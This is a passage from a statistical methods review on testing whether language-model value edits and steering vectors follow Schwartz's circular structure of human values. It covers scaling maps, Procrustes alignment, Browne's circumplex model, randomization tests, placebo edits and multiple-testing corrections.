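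All ten values lie exactly on a circle, and the stress is zero, even though the digits have nothing to do with values. The circle comes from how the correlation is calculated. The correlation first subtracts each column's mean, so the three numbers in a column add up to zero. Any two of them then determine the third, which means every column is a point on the same plane. The correlation also divides each column by its spread, which puts all the points at the same distance from the centre, and therefore on a circle.

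With four edits, the same calculation puts the values on the surface of a sphere, and with ten edits, on the equivalent of a sphere in nine dimensions. Flattening a sphere into two dimensions no longer guarantees a perfect circle, but it still favours a rounded outline.

The meaningless map does put the values in the wrong order. Achievement is next to self-direction, and stimulation is in the same place as benevolence. Only two pairs of neighbours on the map, power with security and tradition with conformity, are also neighbours in Schwartz's theory, about as many as chance would produce. The roundness of a map therefore adds no evidence for the theory beyond what the order of the values provides.

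### Edits without spillover

The map can mislead in a different way if each of the ten edits raises only its target. With the targets left in, every pair of values correlates at −1/9, so all the distances are 1.49. Ten points can't all be equally far apart on a plane, so any flat map must distort some of the distances.

Placing all ten values in an evenly spaced ring gives a stress of 0.338. Placing nine in a ring around the tenth is slightly better, at 0.331. The stress is the same whichever value is in the middle and whatever order the other nine are in. In real data, small errors in the scores would determine which of these arrangements appears, and the result would be a rounded scatter that looks like a rough version of the circle.

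The stress here indicates a poor fit, since Kruskal called even 0.20 poor. Classical scaling also fits poorly, with the best two dimensions capturing only 22% of the variance. An ordinal program may not show the problem, because if it allows tied distances to differ in the map, any arrangement of the ten values has zero stress.

The arrangement from which the search starts can make this scatter look like proof. Most programs move the points step by step until the stress stops falling, so they can stop at an arrangement that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. To guard against this, researchers may start from the theoretical circle, which helps the program find a solution close to the theory if one exists.

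With equal distances, a program that starts from the evenly spaced circle will only resize it, because symmetry keeps the points from moving sideways. The output is then Schwartz's circle in perfect order, even though the edits had no spillover. A safer procedure also starts the search from many random arrangements and from circles in the wrong order. If the wrong orders stay in place with about the same stress, the data don't determine the order.

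### Comparing the map with a target

The orientation of a map is arbitrary, so researchers have to line it up with the theoretical circle before comparing them. Procrustes alignment does this in three steps:

1. Move both maps so that their centres coincide, and scale each so that its squared distances from the centre add up to 1.
2. Rotate, flip and resize one map to make the squared gaps between matching points as small as possible.
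3. Add up the squared gaps that remain. This sum is called the disparity, and *R*² is 1 minus the disparity.

If *X* and *Y* are the tables of coordinates after the first step, *R*² equals (σ₁ + σ₂)², where σ₁ and σ₂ are the singular values (stretch factors) of the matrix *X*ᵀ*Y*. Swapping two neighbours on a perfect circle of ten values lowers *R*² only to 0.93. A map with five neighbouring values at one point and the other five at the opposite point still has an *R*² of 0.42.

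Some of the match also arises by chance. For a rounded map of *n* values in random order, the best rotation matches about 1/(*n* − 1) of the variance on average, and so does the best rotation after a flip. The alignment keeps the better of the two, which raises the average to roughly 1.5/(*n* − 1), or 0.08 for 19 values, 0.17 for ten and 0.50 for four.

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) used this alignment to compare six language models with people. They gave each model a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, at two randomness settings. For each combination of model, prompt and setting, they correlated the scores for the 19 refined values across the 300 runs, drew a map, and aligned it with a map from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. The table shows the range of disparities across models and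 settings.

| Prompt | What it added to the questionnaire | Disparity from the human map |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | 0.42–0.92 |
| Names | A title and surname | 0.12–0.71 |
| Demographic | Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Persona | A short character description written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | An instruction to answer as someone who holds one value | 0.10–0.23 |

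If the disparities use the standard scaling, two unrelated maps of 19 values would differ by about 0.92. GPT-4 with the basic prompt had disparities of 0.92 and 0.88, so it was no closer to the human map than chance. With value anchors, every model came close to the human map, but the advantage over other prompts wasn't always large. Gemma 2 9B reached 0.12 with names alone.

Rozen and colleagues mapped scores rather than shifts, but their value anchors come close to a test of edits. Each anchor is a prompt toward one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws" for conformity. If each value's score before the edit is the same in every run, subtracting it doesn't change any correlation, so a map of the shifts would look the same. The data still include the targeted values, but if each prompt had raised only its target, the values would have been equally far apart instead of in the human order.

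They also explain where the correlations come from. For each anchor, they listed the scores of all 19 values in circular order, starting with the anchored value, and then averaged the lists. In every model except Gemma 2 9B, the averages largely followed a sine wave, high near the anchor and low opposite it. This is good evidence that prompted spillover follows the circle on average. It is weaker evidence about single edits, because averaging removes their irregularities.

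The evidence also comes from one questionnaire, which the models answered in a single session. The pattern could partly come from models keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones, or from similar wording in the items for neighbouring values. Asking the items one after another instead of all at once made little difference to the value-anchor maps of two Llama models (disparities of 0.14 and 0.18, compared with 0.10 to 0.18).

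### A map of directions inside the model

Han and colleagues mapped activation vectors, which are less like shifts than questionnaire scores are. For each of the ten values, they extracted the direction shared by the vectors from ordinary and from instructed responses, then applied principal component analysis to the ten directions. This analysis finds the dimensions along which a set of points varies most and gives the same map as classical multidimensional scaling of the distances between the points.

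In Qwen2.5-7B, two dimensions captured 72.5% of the variance. Ten unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would be nearly perpendicular, and two dimensions would capture only about 22% of their variance. The shared directions therefore have a strong common structure. But two dimensions could fit this well with the values in any order, so the result doesn't show that the structure is Schwartz's circle.

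To test the order, Han and colleagues aligned the maps with the theoretical circle. They compared the results with two baselines, one from random directions and one from the real directions with shuffled value labels. The *R*² for ten values was:

| Model | Shared directions | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
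| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

They conclude that the order of the ten values fits the theory significantly better than chance. The table supports that conclusion only weakly, because the shared directions clearly beat random directions in only one of the three models. The random directions' scores are also puzzling, because they should be about the same as the scores for shuffled labels, which match the expected 0.17 almost exactly.

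The comparison with shuffled labels is weaker evidence than it appears. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 95% interval for shuffled labels runs from 0.160 to 0.181, which is so narrow that it can only describe the average over many shuffles. Single shuffles vary far more, and by a rough calculation about one in eight would reach 0.294. All three results are also below the 0.42 that a map with two clumps of values would get.

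For the four higher-order groups, *R*² was between 0.60 and 0.71, which Han and colleagues call strong alignment. But four groups can form only three different orders around a circle, and even shuffled labels gave an *R*² of 0.46 to 0.56. At most, these maps show that the model's directions for values are related to one another, with some sign of Schwartz's order in the largest of the Qwen and Llama results.

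### Scores that use only the order

Procrustes alignment combines the order of the values with their spacing and their distance from the centre. Since only the order is evidence for the theory, a score that ignores the rest is appealing. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, propose one, the Circular Inversion Score. It lists the values by their angle on the map and counts inversions, meaning pairs that are in the opposite order in the theoretical list. With *D* as the smallest count over all rotations of the observed list and *N* as the number of values,

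score = 1 − *D* / (*N*(*N* − 1)/2).

A score of 1 means perfect order. Zhang and colleagues applied this score to a network they had trained to judge whether an action fits a person's values, using records of human behaviour that included reviews and online comments. They excluded power and security, whose measurements seemed unstable, and mapped the network's internal representations of the other eight values. The score rose from 0.48 before training to 0.75 afterwards, and they interpret this to mean that the network recovered the circular structure.

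The paper gives no chance level for its score of 0.75, which is only slightly above what random orders get. In a sample of 36 random orders of eight values, the formula gives an average of about 0.70, and about a third of the orders reach 0.75. Random orders score this high because the formula takes the minimum over rotations, which picks the most favourable of eight comparisons. The trained network's score is thus weak evidence of the theoretical order. In the network's order, achievement had moved next to self-direction, and hedonism was beside tradition, its opposite.

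The formula also has defects that affect any use of it on edits:

- **It doesn't allow for mirror images.** A map can come out clockwise or anticlockwise, and both are equally correct. A perfect circle that runs in the opposite direction to the list scores only 0.57.
- **It depends on where the theoretical list starts.** Swapping two neighbours in the middle of the list produces one inversion and a score of 0.96. Swapping the first and last values, which are also neighbours on the circle, produces at least six inversions and a score of 0.79.

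Eight values form 28 pairs, so a single order can score only in steps of 1/28. The possible scores nearest the published 0.48 are 0.46 and 0.50, so the published figure may be an average or come from a somewhat different calculation. A better version of the score would try both directions and every starting point of both lists. These choices would raise the scores of random orders too, so researchers would need to recalculate the chance level.

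### Browne's model as a stricter test

A map always gives some arrangement, and judging it is partly subjective. In 1992, the statistician Michael Browne proposed a model that states what the correlations should be if the variables form a circle, so that the data can contradict it. In its simplest form, the correlation between values *i* and *j* is

*r*ᵢⱼ = *z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ(β₀ + β₁ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ)),

where β₀ and β₁ are at least zero and add up to 1. The angles θ are the positions of the values on the circle. Each *z* is between 0 and 1, and its square is the share of that value's variance that the circle accounts for. β₀ allows for a general tendency of all values to rise together. The full model can add cosines with more peaks, so that correlations need not fall with distance in exactly this way.

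A program then finds the parameters that bring the predicted correlations closest to the observed ones and tests whether the remaining differences are larger than sampling error would explain. Researchers can fix the angles at equal spacing or leave them free. Free angles match Schwartz's theory better, since he never claimed that the values were equally spaced. But they also allow the values to fall in any order, so a good fit supports the theory only if the estimated angles follow the predicted order.

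The human circle does not always pass this test. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) collected 318 correlation matrices from 88 studies and the European Social Survey, covering 251,239 people. They grouped matrices with similar correlations into eight clusters and fitted Browne's model to each cluster. Only three clusters both fit the model well and adequately matched the theoretical order.

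Earlier maps from 40 countries had shown the circular order, but Steinmetz and colleagues object that such maps depend on subjective interpretation. They also cite a 1998 analysis that found multidimensional scaling biased toward circles. A language model that fails the stricter test may therefore be as circular as many human samples.

The test also needs enough variables. Ten values have 45 correlations, and the simplest model with free angles has 20 parameters: nine angles (one value's position is arbitrary), ten *z*'s and one β. That leaves 25 degrees of freedom for testing the model's fit. With only five variables, the model has ten parameters for ten correlations, so it can fit almost any data.

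In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) paired each of 33 language models with 21 prompts, most of them aimed at particular values, and measured the values in the text that each pairing produced. A factor analysis reduced these to five broad values: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They then fitted Browne's model to these five variables, and the resulting circle placed social responsibility near rule-following and opposite risk-taking.

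Ye and colleagues say that this verifies a circular structure, but their main text gives no measure of fit. With five variables, a good fit would mean little unless they had restricted the model, for example by fixing the angles. The five values came from the data and not from a theory, so there was no predicted order to confirm. Their analysis describes which values go together across models and prompts, but doesn't test Schwartz's circle or measure shifts from a common starting point.

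The usual method of fitting Browne's model to a shift matrix takes the logarithm of the determinant of the observed correlation matrix. The logarithm is undefined when the determinant is zero, which happens if any column is an exact combination of the others. With ten values and ten edits, the determinant is always zero, so researchers need at least 11 edits and in practice many more. Row centring also makes it zero, however many edits there are, because each value's shift then equals minus the sum of the other nine. Researchers should therefore fit the model to uncentred shifts and let β₀ account for the general rise.

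## Randomization tests and what they rule out

P-values for cosine fits and correlations usually depend on assumptions about the noise in the scores. A randomization test avoids most of those assumptions by randomly reshuffling the value labels many times and counting how often the reshuffled data give a result at least as strong as the actual one.

### Reshuffling the labels of one edit

For a single edit, the test has four steps:

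1. Calculate a statistic from the actual shifts, such as their correlation with step distance.
2. Assign the nine shifts at random to the nine values other than the target.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and count how often a reshuffle does at least as well as the real labels.

If *b* of *m* random reshuffles do at least as well as the real arrangement, the p-value is (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1). The added ones count the real arrangement itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

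With nine values, a computer can quickly check every assignment of shifts to values, so sampling is unnecessary. Nine shifts have 9! = 362,880 orders, but swapping the shifts of two values equally far from the target doesn't change the correlation. There are four such pairs, which leaves 362,880/2⁴ = 22,680 distinct assignments. In the running example, the shifts correlate with step distance at −0.83. Of the 22,680 assignments, 89 give a correlation at least that strong, including the real one, so p = 89/22,680 ≈ 0.004.

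That result rules out one explanation, that the sizes of the shifts are unrelated to the values' places on the circle. Patterns other than a smooth cosine can pass the same test. For example, an edit might raise the four values nearest its target by one amount and lower the other five by the same amount. There are 126 ways to choose which four of the nine values rise, so p is 1/126, or 0.008.

The reshuffled data must go through exactly the same analysis as the real data. If the researcher lets the peak of the cosine move to wherever it fits best, they must do the same for each reshuffle. Otherwise the real labels could fit better just because their peak was free to move.

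### Reshuffling a whole matrix

A shift matrix with ten edits and ten values has 90 entries besides the targets' own shifts. These entries are related, since the nine in each row come from one edit and the nine in each column measure one value. The test therefore shuffles the value labels, because shuffling individual entries would treat them as unrelated. If power and tradition swap labels, they swap in both the rows and the columns, so the targets' own shifts stay on the diagonal, outside the test, and a strong edit remains strong under its new label.

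The statistician Nathan Mantel introduced this test in 1967 to detect clusters of cancer cases in space and time. Social scientists know a general version as the quadratic assignment procedure. As *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* (2017) explains, shuffling rows and columns together preserves the structure of a matrix and breaks only its relationship to the other matrix. With two matrices, it doesn't matter which one the researcher shuffles.

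Ten labels can be ordered around the circle in 3,628,800 ways, but rotating or flipping the circle doesn't change any distance between labels. Each arrangement therefore appears 20 times, which leaves 181,440 distinct arrangements.

### Counting order predictions

In 1987, Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie proposed a randomization test that uses only the order of the numbers. The circle predicts that a value nearer the target has a higher shift than one further away. The test counts how many of these predictions the data meet. The correspondence index is the share of predictions met minus the share violated. It runs from −1 to 1, and a random order gives about 0.

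The nine shifts in the running example form 36 pairs. In four of these pairs, the two values are equally far from power, so the circle makes predictions for the other 32. The data match 27 predictions, violate 4 and tie on 1, which gives an index of (27 − 4)/32 = 0.72. All four violations involve values whose distances from power differ by one step. For example, hedonism rises more than security. Of the 22,680 assignments, 155 have an index at least as high, so p = 0.007. The correlation, which also uses the sizes of the shifts, gives a slightly stronger result.

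The index also works for a table of similarities between values, such as the correlations behind a map. The circle predicts that two values closer together on it will be more similar than any two further apart. Ten values form 45 pairs. Ten pairs are at each distance from one to four steps, and the other five pairs are opposites, five steps apart. Of the 990 ways to compare two pairs, 190 involve equal distances, which leaves 800 predictions. The R package RTHORR (2023) runs the test. It has built-in predictions for six and eight variables, so anyone testing ten values has to supply the 45 distances.

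Locke (2019), in *Development and Validation of a Circumplex Measure of the Interpersonal Culture*, used the test on a questionnaire about how colleagues treat one another. Its eight scales should form a circle, which gives 288 predictions. The answers matched 283 of them, for an index of 0.97 and a p-value below 0.0005. The p-value could not be much lower, because eight variables have only 2,520 distinct orders around a circle, and 1/2,520 is about 0.0004.

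### The smallest possible p-value

A circle of *n* variables has (*n* − 1)!/2 distinct orders, and the real order is always one of them. The p-value therefore can't fall below one divided by that number:

| Variables | Order predictions | Distinct orders | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 6 | 72 | 60 | 0.017 |
| 8 | 288 | 2,520 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 800 | 181,440 | 0.000006 |

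Collecting more data doesn't lower these limits. More prompts make each similarity more precise, but they don't create more orders to compare it with.

Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Occupational Profiling*, had three language models rate 1,636 Chinese occupations on six types of vocational interest, which a standard theory also arranges in a circle. The average correlations decreased with distance around the circle, as the theory predicts, from 0.09 for neighbouring types to −0.08 for types two steps apart and −0.33 for opposite types. But the index was 0.65 and the p-value was 0.136. That p-value is close to 8/60, so apparently about eight of the 60 possible orders fit the ratings at least as well as the theoretical one. For a p-value of 0.05, the theoretical order would have had to be among the best three.

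Randomization tests are most limited for claims about Schwartz's four higher-order groups. Four groups have only three circular orders, one for each way of dividing them into two opposing pairs, so even a perfect match gives p = 1/3. In the feedback experiment by Maio and colleagues, the changes correlated with the theory matrix at 0.95, and the theory's pairing fit clearly better than the other two, but reshuffling the group labels still gives p = 0.33.

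The experiment's strength comes from assigning people to conditions at random, so the natural test reshuffles the participants, not the names of the groups. In a study of edits, replicate edits can take the place of participants. For each replicate, the researcher subtracts the average shift of the two unrelated groups from the shift of the opposing group. If opposition is absent and the replicates are independent, each difference is about as likely to be positive as negative. With five replicates, the probability that all five differences are negative is then 1/32, or about 0.03.

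Han and colleagues reported in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* that the four groups aligned strongly with directions inside three models. The results from any one model cannot establish at the 5% level that the order of the groups is better than chance. If all three models had the best possible order and their results were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1/27, or about 0.04. But two of the models are Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, so their results are unlikely to be independent.

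Researchers can get a much smaller p-value for a claim about groups by reshuffling the individual values, but this tests a different claim, because the p-value may be low only because values in the same group move together, even if there is no pattern in which groups oppose one another. The polarity separation score in *Steering Geometry* has the same ambiguity, though Abootorabi and colleagues report no p-value for it. The score is the average similarity of values in the same family minus that of values in opposing groups. It leaves out unrelated groups, so a high score doesn't show that opposing groups differ more than unrelated ones do.

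### Pairs that share a value

Twenty values form 190 pairs, but the similarities are all computed from just 20 vectors. If the vector for humility is unreliable because few arguments express humility, all 19 similarities that involve it will be unreliable too. A standard test of a correlation assumes that the pairs are independent, which these are not. The same problem arose in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments*, a study of perception that compared people's judgements of how alike objects are with patterns of brain activity. Its researchers reshuffled the object labels 10,000 times instead of using the standard test.

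Abootorabi and colleagues used the standard test on their 190 pairs, which treats the pairs as independent. The resulting error is larger if some values have unusually high or low similarities overall in both matrices. In the worst case, each similarity is the sum of two numbers, one for each value, so the 190 entries contain only 20 independent pieces of information. Correlations from reshuffled labels then have a standard deviation of 0.23, compared with 0.07 under the standard test. A correlation of 0.20 would be published with a p-value of 0.006 when the correct value is about 0.4.

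An evenly spaced circle avoids most of this problem. Every value has the same set of distances to the others, so no row of the theory matrix is higher overall than another. If humility's vector resembles all the others, the theory matrix has no matching row, and the excess largely cancels. The spread of the reshuffled correlations then has an exact upper limit. Hubert (1985), in *Combinatorial data analysis*, describes how to approximate the results of a randomization test from such averages over all possible reshuffles. For *n* evenly spaced values, the average squared correlation over all relabellings is at most 2/(*n*(*n* − 3)), whatever the similarities are. With 20 values, the standard deviation is therefore at most

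√(2/(20 × 17)) = 0.077,

barely more than the 0.073 that the standard test assumes. The limit also holds for rank correlations.

Checking the main result doesn't require rerunning anything. The highest correlation, 0.51 for SAS on the base version of Qwen, is 6.6 standard deviations above zero. For a distribution of any shape, the share lying *z* or more standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/(1 + *z*²), which here is 0.022. The correlation is therefore significant at the 5% level even without assuming a bell curve. This bound can't confirm the published p-value of about 10⁻¹³, which depends on how thin the extreme tail of the distribution is. Only an actual reshuffle could show that.

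For weaker correlations, the formula's upper bound on the p-value is too loose to be conclusive. The unedited activations correlate with the circle at 0.22, which gives a bound of 0.11. The true p-value is probably much lower, but finding it would require rerunning the test. A rerun is also necessary when the theory matrix has uneven rows, as it does with Schwartz's original spacing or with correlations between human personality traits, like those Hunter and colleagues used.

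*Steering Geometry* checks whether the correlations hold for a different set of questions, using new questions, paraphrases and a set that favoured single-label arguments. They held for most methods based on activation differences, though their size sometimes changed noticeably. For example, ODESteer's correlation on Qwen rose from 0.27 to 0.43 when another model paraphrased the questions and answers. But all these checks keep the 20 values in their theoretical order, so they don't test how well a random order would do. Reshuffling the labels tests that but not the effect of different questions, so a convincing study needs both kinds of check.

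Neither method, as used so far, tests whether steering vectors follow the circle better than the unedited activations do. The published p-values compare each correlation with zero, but the unedited activations already have a correlation of 0.22. To test the difference, researchers could resample the questions, recalculate both correlations on each sample, and count how often the steering vectors' correlation is no higher than that of the unedited activations.

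### Noise that follows the circle

Reshuffling the labels assumes that every assignment would be equally likely if there were no real effect. This assumption, called exchangeability, fails if neighbouring values have similar errors, for instance because they share test items.

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, showed how large the resulting error can be. They simulated pairs of unrelated variables at 50 locations on a map, with each variable changing gradually from place to place, as temperature does. A Mantel test at the 5% level should find a relationship in 5% of such cases. When the gradual changes extended over long distances, the tests they examined found a relationship in 25% to 40% of cases, and in up to 55% with 200 locations. In a simulation based on real sites from a study of a parasitic disease in Cameroon, the false-positive rate was 27.5%.

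Reshuffling breaks both the link between the variables and the gradual pattern within the variable whose labels move. A smooth pattern often lines up by accident with another smooth one, but seldom with a jumbled one. The reshuffled correlations are therefore too small, which makes the real one look exceptional by comparison.

The circle's cosine is also smooth, so if shared items make the noise smooth around the circle, an edit with no spillover will match the cosine more often than the reshuffled data suggest. This effect is smaller with nine values than on a map with 50 locations. If the errors of neighbouring values correlate at 0.3 and those of non-neighbouring values are independent, the false-positive rate for one edit at the 5% level rises to roughly 8%. Stronger overlap would raise it further, and testing several edits on the same items would repeat the error.

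One response is to add a third matrix that records how many items each pair of values shares. The researcher removes the part of the theory matrix that this overlap predicts, reshuffles the labels of the remainder and tests whether the remainder still predicts the shifts. *Statistical Inference in Political Networks Research* recommends double semi-partialling, a procedure of this kind by Dekker, Krackhardt and Snijders, over simpler ways of handling three matrices.

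This correction is unlikely to remove the whole problem. Guillot and Rousset tested the partial Mantel test, which is also meant to control for a third matrix. It worked when both variables followed a straight-line trend across the map, but with less regular patterns it produced nearly as many false positives as the simple Mantel test. Removing the shared items is safer than adjusting for them. Where that isn't possible, the noise has to come from real measurements.

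### Placebo edits and other comparisons

To measure the noise, a researcher needs placebo edits, which target no value. A placebo edit is as strong as the real one and might use a random activation vector, fine-tuning on neutral text or a prompt on an unrelated subject. The researcher scores it on the same items as the real edit and analyses its shift profile as if both had the same target.

Suppose we run the analysis for power on 39 random vectors of suitable strength, and five produce a correlation with the circle at least as strong as the one in the running example. The placebo p-value is (5 + 1)/(39 + 1) = 0.15, although reshuffling the labels gave 0.004. Both can be correct, because strong edits of any kind might pull scores toward the middle of the scale, which raises power and lowers benevolence and universalism. The score changes would then track the order of the values on the circle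 whether or not the edit was aimed at power.

The results depend on how researchers match the strength of the placebo vectors to that of the real ones. A random vector of the same length as a real one may hardly affect the model, because it points mostly in directions that the model doesn't use, and so it would be too easy to beat. Matching the effects is fairer, for example by adjusting each vector until it lowers scores on a general knowledge test by the same amount. Researchers can also build a placebo that uses the real training data but doesn't target any particular value. In a random half of the question pairs, they swap the answer that expresses the value with the neutral one, then calculate the vector as usual and scale it to the same strength.

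Random directions are a much weaker standard for comparing vectors with one another, because they have almost no structure. Vectors for ten kinds of fruit would probably also have more structure than random directions. Only the order of the values around the circle can connect the structure to Schwartz's theory, and testing that order requires reshuffling the labels.

Some studies randomise the order of values on the circle instead of the data. For a simple correlation, the two tests are the same, but they differ when the researchers built the circle into the system. Yeste and Rosso penalised their text classifier during training for predicting values far around the circle from the correct one. The penalty brought limited gains, but a circle with the 19 values in random order helped just as much. Without that control, the gains would have looked like support for Schwartz's order.

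They then left the classifier unchanged and added a step that chose each sentence's values as a set, favouring neighbours on the circle and avoiding opposites. The chosen values became more coherent when this step used the true circle, but not when it used a random order. However, they measured coherence against the true circle, which gave the true order a built-in advantage. One random order is also too few to provide a p-value. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19, and when the circle is part of the training, each order requires a new training run.

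| What the researcher randomises | What a low p-value rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Value labels | The values' order on the circle is irrelevant | Shared test items or general damage from editing |
| Circle used in training | Any circular order would have helped as much | A measure of success based on the same circle |
| Direction of the vector | Any disturbance of that strength has the same effect | Effects common to all vectors learned from text |
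| Aim of the edit (placebo) | Editing in general has the same effect | Items or training examples that express both the target and its neighbours |

A randomization test over labels also supports conclusions only about the models and edits in the study. Nili and colleagues describe the same limit for brain data. Reshuffling the labels treats the people in the study as fixed, so a conclusion about people in general needs a test across people, for which their software requires at least 12. To claim that edits to language models in general follow the circle, researchers would need to treat the models as the sample and calculate one correlation for each. Several sizes of the same model would provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

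### Correcting for many tests

With ten edits and a 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% if the tests are independent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which is never less powerful than Bonferroni's, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

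In the GPT-4o results of Han, Choi and colleagues, the fixed-phase correlations of 0.91 for power and 0.76 for hedonism have p-values of about 0.0003 and 0.009 if the noise is normally distributed. Power passes Holm's first threshold of 0.005, but hedonism fails the second, 0.0056, so the procedure stops. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings, not the chance of having any. Its second threshold is 0.05 × 2/10 = 0.01, which hedonism narrowly passes. Because the two methods disagree about hedonism, researchers should choose between them before seeing the results.

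Neither of these methods accounts for how the edits are related, but reshuffling can. In each reshuffle, the researcher relabels the rows and columns of the whole matrix together, recalculates all ten correlations and records only the highest. An edit is significant if its real correlation exceeds 95% of those maximums. If two edits tend to produce similar profiles, their reshuffled correlations will rise and fall together, which makes the correction less severe.

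Comparing several methods, model versions and measures also adds tests. Abootorabi and colleagues' comparison of methods on Qwen has 48 p-values, from eight sets of vectors, two versions of the model and three measures. The strongest results would remain significant even after multiplying each p-value by 48, but CAA's rank correlation on the instruction-tuned version would not, since its p-value would rise from 0.0011 to 0.053. This correction is too strict because the three measures largely repeat one another, but it shows that a p-value of 0.001 is weaker evidence in a table like this than it would be from a single test.

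A claim about edits in general can be tested once, using the average correlation across edits. For GPT-4o, the ten correlations average 0.40. If the row and column labels were reshuffled together, this average would vary around zero. Its standard deviation would be 0.12 if mirrored shifts (the effect of editing value A on value B, and of editing B on A) are unrelated, and 0.17 if they are equal. Assuming a roughly normal distribution, the p-value is between 0.0004 and 0.01. Together, the ten edits are stronger evidence that the order of the values matters than most of them are alone. But many test answers count toward several neighbouring values, so part of that evidence may come from the test items rather than the model.

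## Telling a circle from other patterns

A significant randomization test shows that the order of the values matters, but not that the values form a circle. Some other structures produce shifts that correlate almost perfectly with the circle's cosines.

### Four rivals

A model might have a single axis running from values people admire to values they distrust, for example from universalism to power. An edit would move the model along that axis, and each value would shift according to its place on it.

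The ten values might form four separate clusters instead of a circle, one for each higher-order group. The values in each cluster would rise and fall together, and those in one opposing cluster would move the other way. An edit might also spread to values with similar meanings without lowering any others. Or the values might form a directed causal network, in which raising one value changes certain others, but the effect need not be mutual or weaken with distance around the circle.

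The table gives idealised shifts for an edit toward power.

| Value | Circle, or a single axis from universalism to power | Four clusters | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Security | +0.40 | 0 | +0.50 |
| Hedonism | +0.15 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Conformity | +0.15 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Stimulation | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Tradition | −0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-direction | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |
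| Benevolence | −0.40 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Universalism | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation with the cosine | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

All of these correlations are above 0.58, which noise alone exceeds 5% of the time. There is no column for the causal network because it can produce any profile.

### One axis or two

Editing a model toward power can't show whether its values form a circle or a single axis that ends at power, but editing it toward other values can. On a circle, the peak of the fitted curve moves with the target. On a single axis, the curve always peaks at one end or the other, so an edit toward hedonism would produce a peak at power, 72 degrees from its target.

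Pooling the edits hides this difference. If ten edits follow a single axis perfectly, the 90 shifts in non-target values still correlate at 0.68 with the circle's cosines. That is about four standard deviations above the average correlation for reshuffled labels, so the result would be highly significant in a randomization test.

The GPT-4o results from Han, Choi and colleagues are modest evidence against a single axis. The edit toward power peaked 1 degree from its target, as both a circle and an axis through power predict. Such an axis would put the peaks for stimulation, hedonism, conformity and tradition 72 degrees from their targets, but the fitted distances were 43, 19, 24 and 47 degrees. The evidence is only modest because, of these four, only the curve for hedonism fitted its data better than such curves usually fit noise.

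### Spread without opposition

If an edit affects only nearby values, the shifts have a narrow peak and a flat bottom. Adding a second harmonic to the cosine fit detects this shape:

shift = elevation + *a* × cos(angle from target) + *b* × cos(2 × angle from target) + error

The second cosine peaks at both the target and its opposite. For the neighbours-only profile in the table, *a* is 0.32 and *b* is 0.13, and adding the second cosine raises *R*² from 0.84 to almost 1. In the running example, *b* is −0.01 with a standard error of about 0.08, so there is no sign of a flat bottom. For GPT-4o's edit toward power, *a* is 0.71 and *b* is −0.06.

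Separate tests of the near and far halves of the circle are easier to explain. The near test takes the average shift one step from the target and subtracts the average shift two steps away. The far test takes the average shift three steps away and subtracts the average at four and five steps. The circle predicts a positive result on both tests, whereas the neighbours-only profile gives 0.30 on the near test and 0 on the far test.

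The results are 0.25 and 0.28 for the running example, and 0.42 and 0.48 for GPT-4o's edit toward power. Each test uses about half the data, so it is less precise than the full fit. With a standard error of 0.15 per shift, the near result in the running example barely passes a one-sided test at the 5% level.

### Circle or clusters

The second harmonic barely detects clusters. If four values rise and the opposite five fall by the same amount, *b* is only 8% of *a*. A better test adds a group term to the regression. This term is 1 for two values in the same higher-order group, −1 for values in opposing groups and 0 otherwise. The cosine's coefficient then shows whether distance matters beyond group membership.

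The two predictors are hard to separate because they correlate at 0.77 across the 45 pairs of values. This makes the standard errors of both coefficients about 1.6 times as large as they would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. The most informative pairs are neighbours in different groups, such as power and security. The circle predicts that raising either value will strongly raise the other, while the clusters predict no change.

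The GPT-4o results give the circle little support here. Steering toward power raised security only slightly more than steering toward other values did, and steering toward tradition lowered benevolence, which is next to tradition on the circle but belongs to a different group.

Steering vectors fit the circle better. Besides the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues compared their vectors with a hierarchy that assigns each pair of values a distance of 1 (same subfamily), 2 (same higher-order group), 5 (unrelated groups) or 10 (opposing groups). On the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlations were:

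| Method | With the circle | With the hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| CAA | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.30 |

For 20 values, the circle and the hierarchy correlate at roughly 0.76, depending slightly on how the border values are grouped. If SAS's vectors matched the hierarchy only because it resembles the circle, they should correlate with the hierarchy at about 0.51 × 0.76 = 0.39, which is the published figure. If they matched the circle only because it resembles the hierarchy, they should correlate with the circle at about 0.30, well below the actual 0.51. CAA and SphericalSteer show the same pattern, though they share a direction, while ODESteer's results slightly favour the hierarchy.

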